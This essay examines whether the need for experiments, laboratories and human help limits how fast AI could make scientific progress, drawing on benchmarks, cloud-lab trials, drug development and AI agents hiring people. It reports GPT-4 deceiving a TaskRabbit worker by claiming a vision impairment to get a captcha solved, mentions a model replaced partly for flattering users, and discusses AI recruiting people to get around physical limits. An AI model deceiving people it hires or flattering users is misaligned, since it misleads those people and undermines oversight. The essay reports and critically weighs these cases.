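The searchers in the simulation also run one test at a time. If a tenth of the hypotheses are productive, a laboratory that tests twenty random ones at once has an 88% chance of at least one success per round, so more equipment can make up for worse judgement about which hypotheses to test. But as with Anissimov's warehouses of machines, testing in parallel cannot help when each test depends on the last. Luuk adds that it requires access to a lot of equipment.

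### Fewer rounds and shorter ones

The waiting time is roughly the number of rounds of testing that must happen in sequence, multiplied by the length of each round. Anissimov suggests ways of reducing both, as do Yudkowsky and Soares.

A better reasoner could reduce the number of rounds of experiments by finding the answer in old observations, or by running many tests at once and untangling the complicated results afterwards. It could also build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. It could shorten each round by looking for a faster test that is just as reliable, or by replacing one slow test with many quick, less reliable ones. It could also build better equipment. One proposal is a bacterium that makes every drug the AI wants to try, so that the AI places one laboratory order instead of many. Another is a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that the AI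 would not have to wait for people to carry out its instructions.

Some of these clearly work, within limits. If a quick test is right 70% of the time, the majority verdict of 25 such tests is right about 98% of the time, as long as their errors are independent. Repetition doesn't help if the errors have a common cause. For example, testing a drug on ten thousand mice cannot reveal a side effect that occurs only in humans. The radio-controlled bacterium would remove delays caused by people, but someone would first have to develop it, and its cells would still need time to grow.

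Building for several possibilities works best when there are few of them. Yudkowsky and Soares cite navigation satellites with two clocks, one corrected for Einstein's theory and one not. The test satellite engineers launched in 1977 instead had a correction they could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about three weeks, saw the clock drift as the theory predicted, and then switched it on. One switch covered both possibilities, but ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, and a design that works for all of them may be impossible.

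Their main historical example is general relativity. They say it took eight years for anyone to test the theory on new data, which astronomers did by measuring the bending of starlight during the 1919 eclipse. They argue that careful thinkers did not need to wait, because the theory already explained the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. They also suggest that a faster civilisation would have found a quicker test. They give the example of clocks on satellites, which can test the theory in less than a day, but acknowledge that this requires having satellites already.

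The history of general relativity only partly supports the view that better reasoning reduces the need for experiments. In 1911, before he had finished the theory, Einstein published a figure for how far the Sun bends starlight that was half the correct one. He found the right figure in 1915 through further reasoning, without a new measurement, which supports the view. But one of the best physicists alive had the wrong answer for four years, and a good photograph of an eclipse could have exposed the error.

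Mercury also shows how old data can mislead. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained oddities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune very close to where he had predicted. He later proposed another unseen planet, which came to be called Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but it does not exist. He reasoned in much the same way both times, so the quality of his argument was a poor guide to which planet was real.

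The Human Genome Project is better evidence that people can speed up slow research by working on the bottleneck. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using improved methods and equipment. But the project still took 13 years, and developing those methods was part of the work. About 8% of the genome, mostly long repetitive stretches, remained unread until 2022, when researchers completed it with newer machines. Sequencing is also unusually easy to divide up, because many machines can read different stretches at once.

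The last example compares software with space probes. Programmers can fix mistakes cheaply, so they find them by trying things. A failed probe is very expensive, so engineers think much longer before launch and fit probes with general-purpose instruments that they can control from Earth. This shows that people run fewer tests when tests are expensive. But the careful thought mostly replaces extra launches. Engineers still test probes heavily on the ground, shaking them and putting them in vacuum chambers, and they rely on what earlier missions found.

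Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the need for experiments would limit an AI much less than people tend to assume. Their examples make a good case that a better reasoner would need less time than human scientists do, but none shows a large body of new physical knowledge being gained within days.

### Limits on the returns to intelligence

The example of planes and pilots comes from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which takes a middle position. The essay lists five limits on what extra intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, inherently complex or chaotic problems, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics. Amodei expects powerful AI to work around many of these limits over time, for instance by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals.

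Amodei guesses that powerful AI could speed up progress in biology at least tenfold, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of discoveries into 5 to 10. He argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. Many of them are tools, such as new kinds of microscope. The same researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. He thinks most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so an AI could work on many at once.

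Amodei is very sceptical about achieving 100 years of progress in one year, but open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate. He thinks researchers must repeat the cycle of designing and testing a minimum number of times to learn things that nobody could deduce, and one year is too short for experiments that have to happen in sequence. His view is therefore close to Luuk's on how soon a single result can arrive, but he is much more optimistic about how many results can arrive together.

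Amodei's main example of a discovery that came late for lack of insight is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He says scientists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. But much of that delay was due to missing knowledge. Researchers noticed the system's repeated DNA sequences in 1987 without knowing what they did. In 2005 several groups found that the DNA between the repeats matched DNA from viruses, which they could do only because those viruses had been sequenced. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that the system protects bacteria, and in 2012 researchers showed how to redirect it to cut a chosen stretch of DNA. A better reasoner might well have shortened some of these steps, but it could not have saved the whole 25 years by thinking alone.

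In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind discuss a related limit on AI's own progress. The "Abstraction Barrier" is the hypothesis that AI trained mainly on human writing may stay within human concepts. They think it highly improbable that a modern model whose training text contained only science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics.

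The thought experiment does not separate a lack of concepts from a lack of observations. Nobody before Newton had measured the light that hot gases give off, which was part of the evidence for quantum mechanics, so even a reasoner who could easily invent the concepts would have had no reason to believe the theory. Asking the model to find Newton's law of gravity would be a cleaner test, because Johannes Kepler had already published accurate descriptions of how the planets move.

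Genewein and colleagues say that an AI faces an "Embodied Bottleneck" if it does need to form new concepts from raw observations, because those concepts and the rules for using them have to survive tests against physical reality. Their reasons are much like Kelly's. Chemical reactions run at fixed rates, moving matter takes time, and some systems, such as a new organism, are too complex to simulate accurately enough. The bottleneck could hold AI's own growth to the pace of experimental science, though they treat its importance as an open question.

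An AI that freely invented new concepts would still be limited by the need to run experiments, and so would a larger number of AI researchers. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They think a company could add that many AI researchers within hours or weeks, but these would still need experiments and data.

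Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that learning much more from each piece of data, as people often predict future AI will, would not help with most practical tasks because the relevant data does not exist. He argues that simulation would not help either, because a system confined to a data centre cannot tell whether it is improving at a task it has never attempted. He compares this to playing the board game Twilight Imperium. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but within five minutes of starting a twelve-hour game, the plan has almost no bearing on what happens.

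Reed admits that his claim about the missing data is partly a guess. His argument is also weaker where the rules are known exactly. In chess, for example, Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games.

### When the test is a computation

Mathematics shows how fast AI can advance when it doesn't need physical experiments. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He produced the proof with the company's AI model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), the hypothesis was the latest of hundreds of long-standing open problems that people had solved with AI since September.

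The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude worked on it for about six weeks and that the Lean community confirmed it the next day. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with the standard statement of the hypothesis, and separate programs then checked the proof itself.

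The final check took only about a day of the six weeks, so faster thinking could speed up almost all of the work. More computing power can speed up the checking too. If Alpöge had instead proposed a drug, six weeks of work would have produced a candidate that still had to be tested. AI has now helped achieve the proof on Yudkowsky's list, but not the cures.

The proof also weakens the case for an Abstraction Barrier, at least in mathematics. Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times that an earlier AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis used many familiar ideas, but that his first impression of the new proof was of something completely different. Mathematicians are still working out whether it contains new concepts. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence does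 not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

Fast checking may partly explain such a gap. An AI can try an enormous number of proofs during training and find out at once which ones work, but it cannot practise drug discovery this way because the tests are slow. Slow tests can therefore delay a particular discovery and make it harder for an AI to become good at discovery in that field.

### A measured gain in AI research

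Experiments on AI systems fall between mathematics and laboratory science because they run on computers, but their results are noisy and can take hours. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose such experiments. It used eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test proposed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. This agent was the same in every run. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours, running one experiment at a time.

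Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and had at least two attempt each task under the same conditions. They compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. A model that needed 10 chip-hours to reach a score the expert reached in 20 counted as twice as efficient. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost about $282, compared with about $9,100 for a human expert.

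This is the closest anyone has come so far to measuring the advantage that Luuk had to assume. A factor of 2.3 would cut the seven years of waiting to about three. Since December 2025 the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, so the factor could soon be much larger. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

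Jaffe and Sherburn also tested directly whether thought can replace experiments. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts. They compared these predictions with a naive forecast that each experiment would score the same as the one before it. The best models closed about half the gap between that forecast and the highest accuracy possible given the random noise. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by late 2030. In another trial, they made Claude Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments. It wrote down predictions in advance and was about 1.4 times as efficient, though the result was too uncertain to rule out no gain.

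These gains may not carry over to physical research. An AI researcher can often save computing time by trying an idea on a small model first, or by stopping a run as soon as it looks bad. A biologist cannot make a small-scale version of a mouse to get an early answer. Engineers sometimes speed up ageing tests by heating a material, but they have to check that the heated material fails in the same way as one that has aged naturally.

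TasteVal also provides a clear measure of success that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid that measure on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more, but with only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. Scientists often have to work out what to measure, and a convenient measurement can mislead them, as when a drug shrinks tumours without helping patients live longer.

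The benchmark gives the models a problem to solve, so it does not test whether they can choose one worth solving. Anthropic built a separate benchmark, TASTE, to test part of that skill with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the preferred answers 77% of the time. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 agreed with them at most 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

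Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions in TasteVal, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so this doesn't show that the models are less original than people. But it suggests that the models' efficiency came mostly from adjusting and combining known methods, which will help less in fields where the necessary method does not exist yet.

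The models' most worrying weakness for laboratory work was their handling of random variation. The strongest human experts first repeated the same run to measure how much the results varied, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. On a computer, this wastes only a few hours, because a run is easy to repeat under the same conditions. In a laboratory, two dishes of cells can differ in age, temperature and handling, and a researcher who mistakes the effect of such a difference for a discovery may spend months following it up.

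## Laboratories that AI can run or order from

An AI system without hands can still run a physical experiment if a laboratory will accept its instructions. A *cloud laboratory* takes instructions for experiments over the internet, and its robots do most of the physical work.

Self-driving laboratories, which also choose their own experiments, are older than today's language models. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a review from 2026, traces them to Adam, a "robot scientist" whose design appeared in 2004. Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with its own equipment, and people later confirmed its conclusions by hand. Its successor, Eve, predicted which compounds were worth testing as drugs instead of screening them all. Both were built for a narrow range of experiments, whereas a language model can propose experiments in almost any field.

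### One round at Ginkgo Bioworks

In one of the best-documented recent cases, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with a robotic laboratory in Boston, tested whether OpenAI's model GPT-5 could make *cell-free protein synthesis* cheaper. This method produces proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria and mix the extract, called lysate, with DNA, salts, energy sources and other ingredients. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the amount from its brightness.

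In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues explain that GPT-5 began each round by writing recipes for plastic plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate held four copies of 78 recipes, plus controls. A program then rejected any design the robots could not carry out, such as one that used an out-of-stock ingredient. The team requested twice as many designs as it needed because some always failed this check.

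Ginkgo's software turned the surviving designs into instructions for the robots. These are one-armed machines in glass cases, linked by a track, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026). The robots filled the wells, left most plates at 30°C for about 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 then took about an hour to analyse the results and propose new recipes, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

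Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes on 480 plates that GPT-5 had designed. Other tests brought the total to about 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

People still did much of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the programs that ran the machines. They also grew the bacteria, made the lysate, bought the DNA from an outside company, prepared the liquids, and loaded and unloaded the machines. In the first round, GPT-5 noted that results from copies of the same recipe varied by more than 40%. The staff cut this to a median of 17% by diluting some ingredients and replacing or adjusting others that were forming solids. GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 new ingredients, and the staff ordered those that were on sale. Most of the enzymes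 it suggested were not on sale, so they were never tested.

Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. On one, a unit conversion mistake left every well with only two sugars. On the other, GPT-5 included so many ingredients that the calculated amount of water was negative, and the technicians ran the plate anyway with slightly more liquid than planned.

The 40% saving probably overstates what GPT-5 contributed. Smith and colleagues' figures imply that about half the saving came from getting more protein out of each litre, and half from a cheaper mixture. Over four-fifths of the saving on the mixture came from using less lysate and DNA, the two most expensive ingredients. But the laboratory's standard procedure fixed the amounts of both, so GPT-5 does not seem to have chosen them. The staff also improved the lysate and the DNA after the third round, at the same time as GPT-5 received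 a computer, internet access and the paper describing the previous record, so nobody can tell how much each change helped.

GPT-5's recipes mattered because the mixture had to make more protein from less lysate. But the team had optimised them for a single protein, and when it tried one of the best recipes on 12 others, only six showed up clearly in a standard test. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the practical details of laboratory work still need experienced operators.

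The project took six months. If all the plates in a round incubated together, the six 20-hour incubations account for only five days of that, and GPT-5's reasoning took about six hours. Most of the remaining time presumably went on preparing materials, passing hundreds of plates through shared machines and improving the procedure. Smith and colleagues completed the last three rounds in two months, but that is still about 20 days per round. A better-organised laboratory could therefore make this kind of research many times faster before the chemistry became the limit.

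### Setting up and placing orders

Part of the delay comes from preparing experiments for the robots. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks translating an experiment into steps that a robot can follow, according to AZoM's *Open Source AutoLabs Tool Speeds Battery Science Innovation at PNNL*. Automation then lets researchers do five to ten times as many experiments as they could by hand.

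The laboratory's AutoLabs system uses language models to do this translation. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* describes a trial with five experiments. The system's final version produced instructions that loaded correctly every time for four, but the robot fully carried out only two. A person reviews the instructions before the robot starts.

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard gives different instruments a common set of commands, such as reading or setting a temperature. The company says this cuts the work of connecting instruments from weeks to hours or minutes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used the standard to measure how the effects of a substance change with dose, and worked about three times faster than before.

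The standard also lets operators describe an instrument in plain language, including details they had kept in their heads, so an AI can read some of their tacit knowledge. But operators can only write down what they think to mention. When protein samples foamed at the drug company Genentech, Claude mistook the resulting errors for software bugs, and researchers had to guide it to the physical cause.

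An AI system can also use a commercial laboratory that it does not control. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a trial in which Claude designed small proteins meant to stick to 15 target proteins, an early step towards many drugs. People placed the orders, and two companies made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 worked, covering 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate was 23 to 35%, depending on the set-up, compared with 10 to 15% in a typical project.

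Claude spent 24 or 48 hours on each design session, while a specialist might need weeks or months. The laboratory tests still took weeks, and they were essential. Even after Claude had discarded the candidates that looked worst on a computer, almost three-quarters of the designs failed in the tests, including all 90 for one target.

Some of this waiting is queueing. Anthropic also gave Claude raw measurements of a chemical sample from a contract laboratory. Each measurement had taken only minutes, but the laboratory's report arrived four days after the first measurement, partly because the laboratory did other work in between. Claude processed the same files in 23 minutes.

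Money is a small obstacle to simple experiments. Scientific American reports that Ginkgo opened its cloud laboratory to outside researchers in March 2026, with runs starting at $39. Ginkgo is also due to build a 97-robot laboratory for the US Department of Energy by 2030. Permission may be a bigger obstacle than price, since a laboratory's owner can refuse an order and its staff can stop a run.

Even AI companies expect to need such laboratories. Anthropic has set up its own in the San Francisco area, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026). Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, said that real laboratory work would remain the final test in biology "for a while", and that using AI to automate this work was still at a very early stage.

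### Fast experiments and slow checking

Some materials can go through the whole cycle in minutes. In 2026 researchers at North Carolina State University and Brown University used a self-driving laboratory called PoLARIS to look for brighter lead-free *nanoplatelets*, which are light-emitting crystals billionths of a metre thick. It made each sample in tiny flowing droplets, measured its light and adjusted the next recipe. StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* (2026) reports that the laboratory found brighter materials within 12 hours. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*, it ran 120 experiments in that time, or one every six minutes.

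Identifying a new compound is harder than measuring brightness, as a dispute over the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, showed. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described how the lab's robots mixed and heated powders to make compounds that computers had predicted. Software then identified each product from the pattern of X-rays it scattered. The team reported making about 40 new compounds in 17 days.

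Other chemists soon objected. In January 2024 a group that included Robert Palgrave of University College London reported "systematic errors all the way through", according to Chemistry World's *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?*. Similar crystals can scatter X-rays in almost the same way, so software can mistake a known compound for a new one.

Szymanski and colleagues rechecked the patterns by hand and published an *Author Correction* in 2026. They confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the system that made the predictions, not necessarily to science. It took people about two years to establish that the laboratory's robots, in 17 days of work, had mostly made the intended compounds, though fewer of them may have been discoveries.

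Automation can also multiply mistakes that nobody notices. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination, mixed-up samples, gradual drift and silent failures among the problems of automated biology. A technician might notice that a liquid has turned cloudy, but a robot will detect this only if it has a suitable sensor and software that can recognize cloudiness.

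### How many experiments the software saves

Robots let a laboratory run more experiments, and good software reduces the number it needs. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, collected published measurements of this second gain, mostly from materials science. They used a simple ratio:

acceleration factor = experiments needed by the standard method / experiments needed by the software

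where both methods have to reach the same result. The median factor was 6, and the range was from 1.3 to 100. It tended to be higher when the software had more ingredients or settings to adjust, since there are then far more combinations to search.

But the "standard method" was usually choosing experiments at random, which no competent scientist would do. In one of the few comparisons with people, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for making a material, and the software needed 10. In another study, 50 expert chemists tried to improve the yield of a reaction by choosing among experiments whose results the researchers already knew. The chemists were ahead for the first five experiments, but the software had overtaken their average by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, while none of the chemists found them in 100.

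Most of the measurements also came from replaying old data or from computer models, where every result is available immediately. In a real laboratory, fewer experiments do not always take less time. Suppose a battery takes three months to wear out. A laboratory with 60 chargers could test 60 random designs in three months. Software that found an equally good battery in ten tests, each chosen after the previous one finished, would need two and a half years. In practice, it would choose several designs at a time and try to predict a battery's life from its first few weeks. But the slower the test, the less the software can use its main advantage, learning from each result before choosing the next test.

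### Waiting for living things

Under good conditions, gut bacteria can divide every 20 minutes and yeast about every 90 minutes, but many human cells need a day or more. Robots can grow thousands of cultures at once and check them through the night, which saves a lot of labour but does not make the cells divide faster.

The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes a self-driving laboratory for yeast built by researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The system generated 1,933 hypotheses about how amino acids affect yeast, but the capacity to test them was scarce. The researchers chose some involving five amino acids to test, and robots grew the cultures and tracked their growth. People still did some of the physical work.

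Animal studies take longer. The usual test of whether a drug causes cancer in rodents lasts about two years, because tumours take time to appear. A study of whether a treatment extends the lives of ordinary laboratory mice takes two to three years, unless it starts with old animals. Researchers can sometimes use an earlier sign, such as a change in the blood that predicts later disease, but to check that the sign is reliable they must wait for the outcome at least once or find old samples from people or animals whose later health is known.

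### Rentosertib

The drug rentosertib shows how these delays add up. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes it steadily harder to breathe. Insilico Medicine (2026), the company that developed it, says AI identified the protein the drug acts on and helped design the molecule.

Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Clinical Research News, 2026) that the company, at its fastest, develops a candidate drug from scratch in 9 to 18 months. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," he added. For rentosertib, this first stage took about 18 months and ended in early 2021. Insilico then had to test the drug in animals and healthy volunteers before trying it on patients.

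An early trial gave 71 patients either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. In the group on the highest dose, the amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres. The result was encouraging, but the groups were small, and the investigators called for longer, larger trials, according to AJMC, a medical news site.

The Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval, will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks. Insilico announced that the first patient received a dose on 9 September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Approval would then come about nine years after the company chose the molecule. If AI had found the molecule instantly, the whole project would have been only about a seventh shorter.

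Not all of those nine years were biologically necessary. The 52 weeks account for only about a quarter to a third of the three to four years that remain. Companies also have to find patients, collect and analyse the data, and wait for regulators. More clinics, better software and faster reviews could shorten all of this. Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are often slow because the drugs barely work, so it takes a lot of evidence to show that they work at all. A drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients, so designing more effective drugs could speed up trials too.

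Even with a stronger drug, doctors would still have to follow patients taking it for a year to learn what a year of treatment does. Untreated patients typically lose around 200 millilitres of lung capacity in a year, and a drug that helps for 12 weeks may stop helping later. Some side effects also appear only after months of use.

### Where automation helps most

Comparing the time a process takes with the time people actually wait for a result shows how much automation could save.

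| Work | Time the process itself takes | Total wait | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and measuring nanoplatelets | Minutes | 6 minutes per experiment | The process |
| Analysing a chemical sample | Minutes | 4 days | Queueing and paperwork |
| Cell-free protein synthesis | About 20 hours | 3 to 4 weeks per round | Handling |
| Phase 3 trial of rentosertib | 52 weeks per patient | 3 to 4 years to approval | Recruitment, follow-up and review |

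Automation should therefore help most in chemistry, protein engineering and the search for materials that are quick to make and test. In these fields people spend most of their time on preparation, handling and waiting in queues, so a tenfold gain in speed is physically possible. PoLARIS has already removed most of this delay, though only for one family of materials and one easily measured property.

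The speed of research on ageing, chronic disease, long-term side effects and the durability of materials depends much more on how long the process under study takes. Learning what a drug does to patients over a year takes a year, even if an AI system with excellent laboratories could find thousands of other promising drugs in that time.

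## People as an AI's eyes and hands

Even heavily automated laboratories need people. Ginkgo's staff loaded the machines that tested GPT-5's recipes, and people placed the orders for Claude's proteins. Outside laboratories, few machines take instructions over the internet, so an AI system that needs a parcel collected or a building inspected usually has to find a person to do it. Those who think physical limits matter little see recruiting people as the easiest way around them, because there are already billions of people in the world and they routinely work for others they have never met.

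The If Anyone Builds It supplement compares such an AI to a crime boss in prison and gives some early cases of software influencing what people do. When OpenAI turned off ChatGPT-4o, partly to replace it with a model that flattered users less, many users demanded it back. Language models have planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and another model led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. But going to a parade or complaining about a discontinued product takes little effort and carries little risk, so these cases are weak evidence about what people would do for an AI if the work were hard, dull or risky.

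The best-known early case of an AI hiring someone dates from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could acquire resources by itself. One obstacle was a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

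According to the Center's own record, the evaluators used the prompt to tell GPT-4 that it could not solve captchas, give it login details for TaskRabbit and assign it the task of hiring someone. People often leave this out and tell the story as if GPT-4 had arranged everything. A critical blog post, *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, stresses how much the evaluators supplied. The episode shows that a model could deceive a worker in a short exchange, but it is poor evidence that a model could find, fund and manage one.

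### The steps of a delegated job

Suppose an AI agent decides to send someone to see whether a shop in another city has closed down. It has to find a person, describe the job, pay for it, check the result and correct any mistakes.

An AI can now find a person to hire fairly easily. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people by skill, location and price, or post a job and choose among the applicants. The site suggests hiring people to inspect a storefront, collect a package or document an event. The search is likely to fail if the job is in a remote place or needs a rare skill.

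An AI agent that relies on people for physical work has to describe the job to them, which is difficult when it has never seen the place. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, describes an agent that runs a café and applied to the police for permission to put seats outside. The agent enclosed its own sketch of the street, which it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision.

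To pay workers, an agent needs a card or an account, which its user normally has to provide, as Krook notes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents that hire people. RentAHuman holds the money until the requester approves the work. This protects the agent from paying for work that wasn't done, but the worker has to trust the requester to approve finished work.

Checking the work is harder. A photograph of a closed shop might be old, show a different shop or come from an image generator. The agent could pay three strangers to visit separately and go by what most of them report. This is cheap for a shopfront but would not help much with a repair inside a wall, which later visitors could not see either.

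Corrections use up time and goodwill. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents* describes how WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered to work for $5 an hour on RentAHuman. No AI agent contacted him, so he started applying for jobs, including one putting up flyers for 50 cents each. His contact changed the meeting point while Rogers was in a cab, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. He earned nothing in two days.

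Rogers had also hesitated when an AI agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers. Adi sent him ten messages within 24 hours and then emailed him, which he found off-putting. Sending messages takes software almost no effort, so an agent can easily send more than a worker will tolerate. However fast the agent thinks, it also has to wait for the worker to travel.

### Many workers and little demand

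Soon after its launch, RentAHuman claimed more than 81,000 workers and about 80 active AI agents, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. Within two weeks it reported 539,000 workers. The figure had passed 776,000 by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), and was about 787,000 in early December.

On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, the founder reports 500,000 users and revenue of $20,000 a month, or four cents per user, two weeks after the launch. These are the company's own figures, and signing up doesn't commit anyone to anything.

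Two independent researchers, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), collected the 303 job listings publicly visible on 20 February for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, meaning connections built for software. The median pay was $25 per worker, excluding two joke listings that offered about a million dollars.

People can also post jobs through a programmatic channel, so its use doesn't prove that an AI posted the job. But some accounts were clearly automated. The busiest posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Another system gave workers a return address that every computer uses to refer to itself, so a report sent there would never have left the worker's own computer. Mehta and Deshkumar treat this address as a sign that software wrote the listing.

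The jobs were strange and varied. One automated system posted a job for people to phone a public library and report the answers in a machine-readable form. An agent called Clawdia posted a request for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man at the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Another post offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body", and received 31 applications.

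Very few of the jobs seem to have led to finished work. The 303 listings had places for 12,049 workers, since a single listing can ask hundreds of people to follow the same social media account. Workers had filled 295 places, or 2.4%. (Mehta and Deshkumar's text gives 295 as the number of listings filled, but their breakdown shows it counts places. One of their tables puts the share filled at only 0.8%.) Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those had no worker recorded. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a job and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

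The site was new, and agents can also book people directly, which public listings would not show. But a later, larger study showed little improvement. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 listings visible on 31 May. Of these, 48.5% required physical action, and requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779. YeckehZaare cautions that a cancelled listing is not necessarily a failed job, since the data do not show whether anyone did the work.

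The site labelled the requester as a person in 676 of the listings and as an agent or bot in 72 (one of them from a rival site), with the rest unclear. The 72 appeared under only 20 names, and nobody had verified the labels. In February the site had labelled nearly every requester as human, including all those using programmatic channels, so comparing the two studies does not show whether AI demand rose or fell. Two competing sites were almost empty. Even if all 72 listings came from AI agents, there were thousands of registered workers for each listing.

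Workers and requesters also had little reason to trust each other. Nearly a third of the listings required proof of identity and 37.1% required photographs. These requirements make cheating harder, but they also make low-paid errands less attractive to honest workers.

AI agents may be able to use human labour despite weak demand on RentAHuman. Most agents probably have few physical errands, and when they do have one, they can often use an ordinary courier, plumber or delivery app instead. These businesses have trained staff, insurance and a reputation to protect, so agents have much less need to check the work themselves.

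### People as sensors

An agent often needs only information about the physical world. In the May listings, 75% of those labelled as coming from agents or bots involved physical action, compared with 44.7% of those from people. Much of the difference came from research fieldwork, which made up 30 of the 72 listings. YeckehZaare noticed the pattern only after seeing the data and regards it as a hypothesis.

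Umang Bhatt, who studies trustworthy AI at the University of Cambridge, describes this use of people in *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*. He calls the observations an agent can request from people a "Human API", after the programming term for the set of requests one program can make to another. An insurer's agent asks a driver to photograph a dented car, and a hospital's agent asks a junior doctor to check whether a patient's legs are swollen.

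A single observation can give an AI enough information to take several further steps. In one of Bhatt's examples, an agent suspects that a patient has a neurological condition and books her a brain scan. Once it has the result, it can compare it with earlier scans, order blood tests and find a specialist without asking her anything more. This supports the view that an AI can accomplish a lot with little physical access, because it may need a person for only a few minutes of a long process. People carrying phones can also provide some of the regular feedback needed to steer an unpredictable system, as long as the system changes slowly enough for them to keep up.

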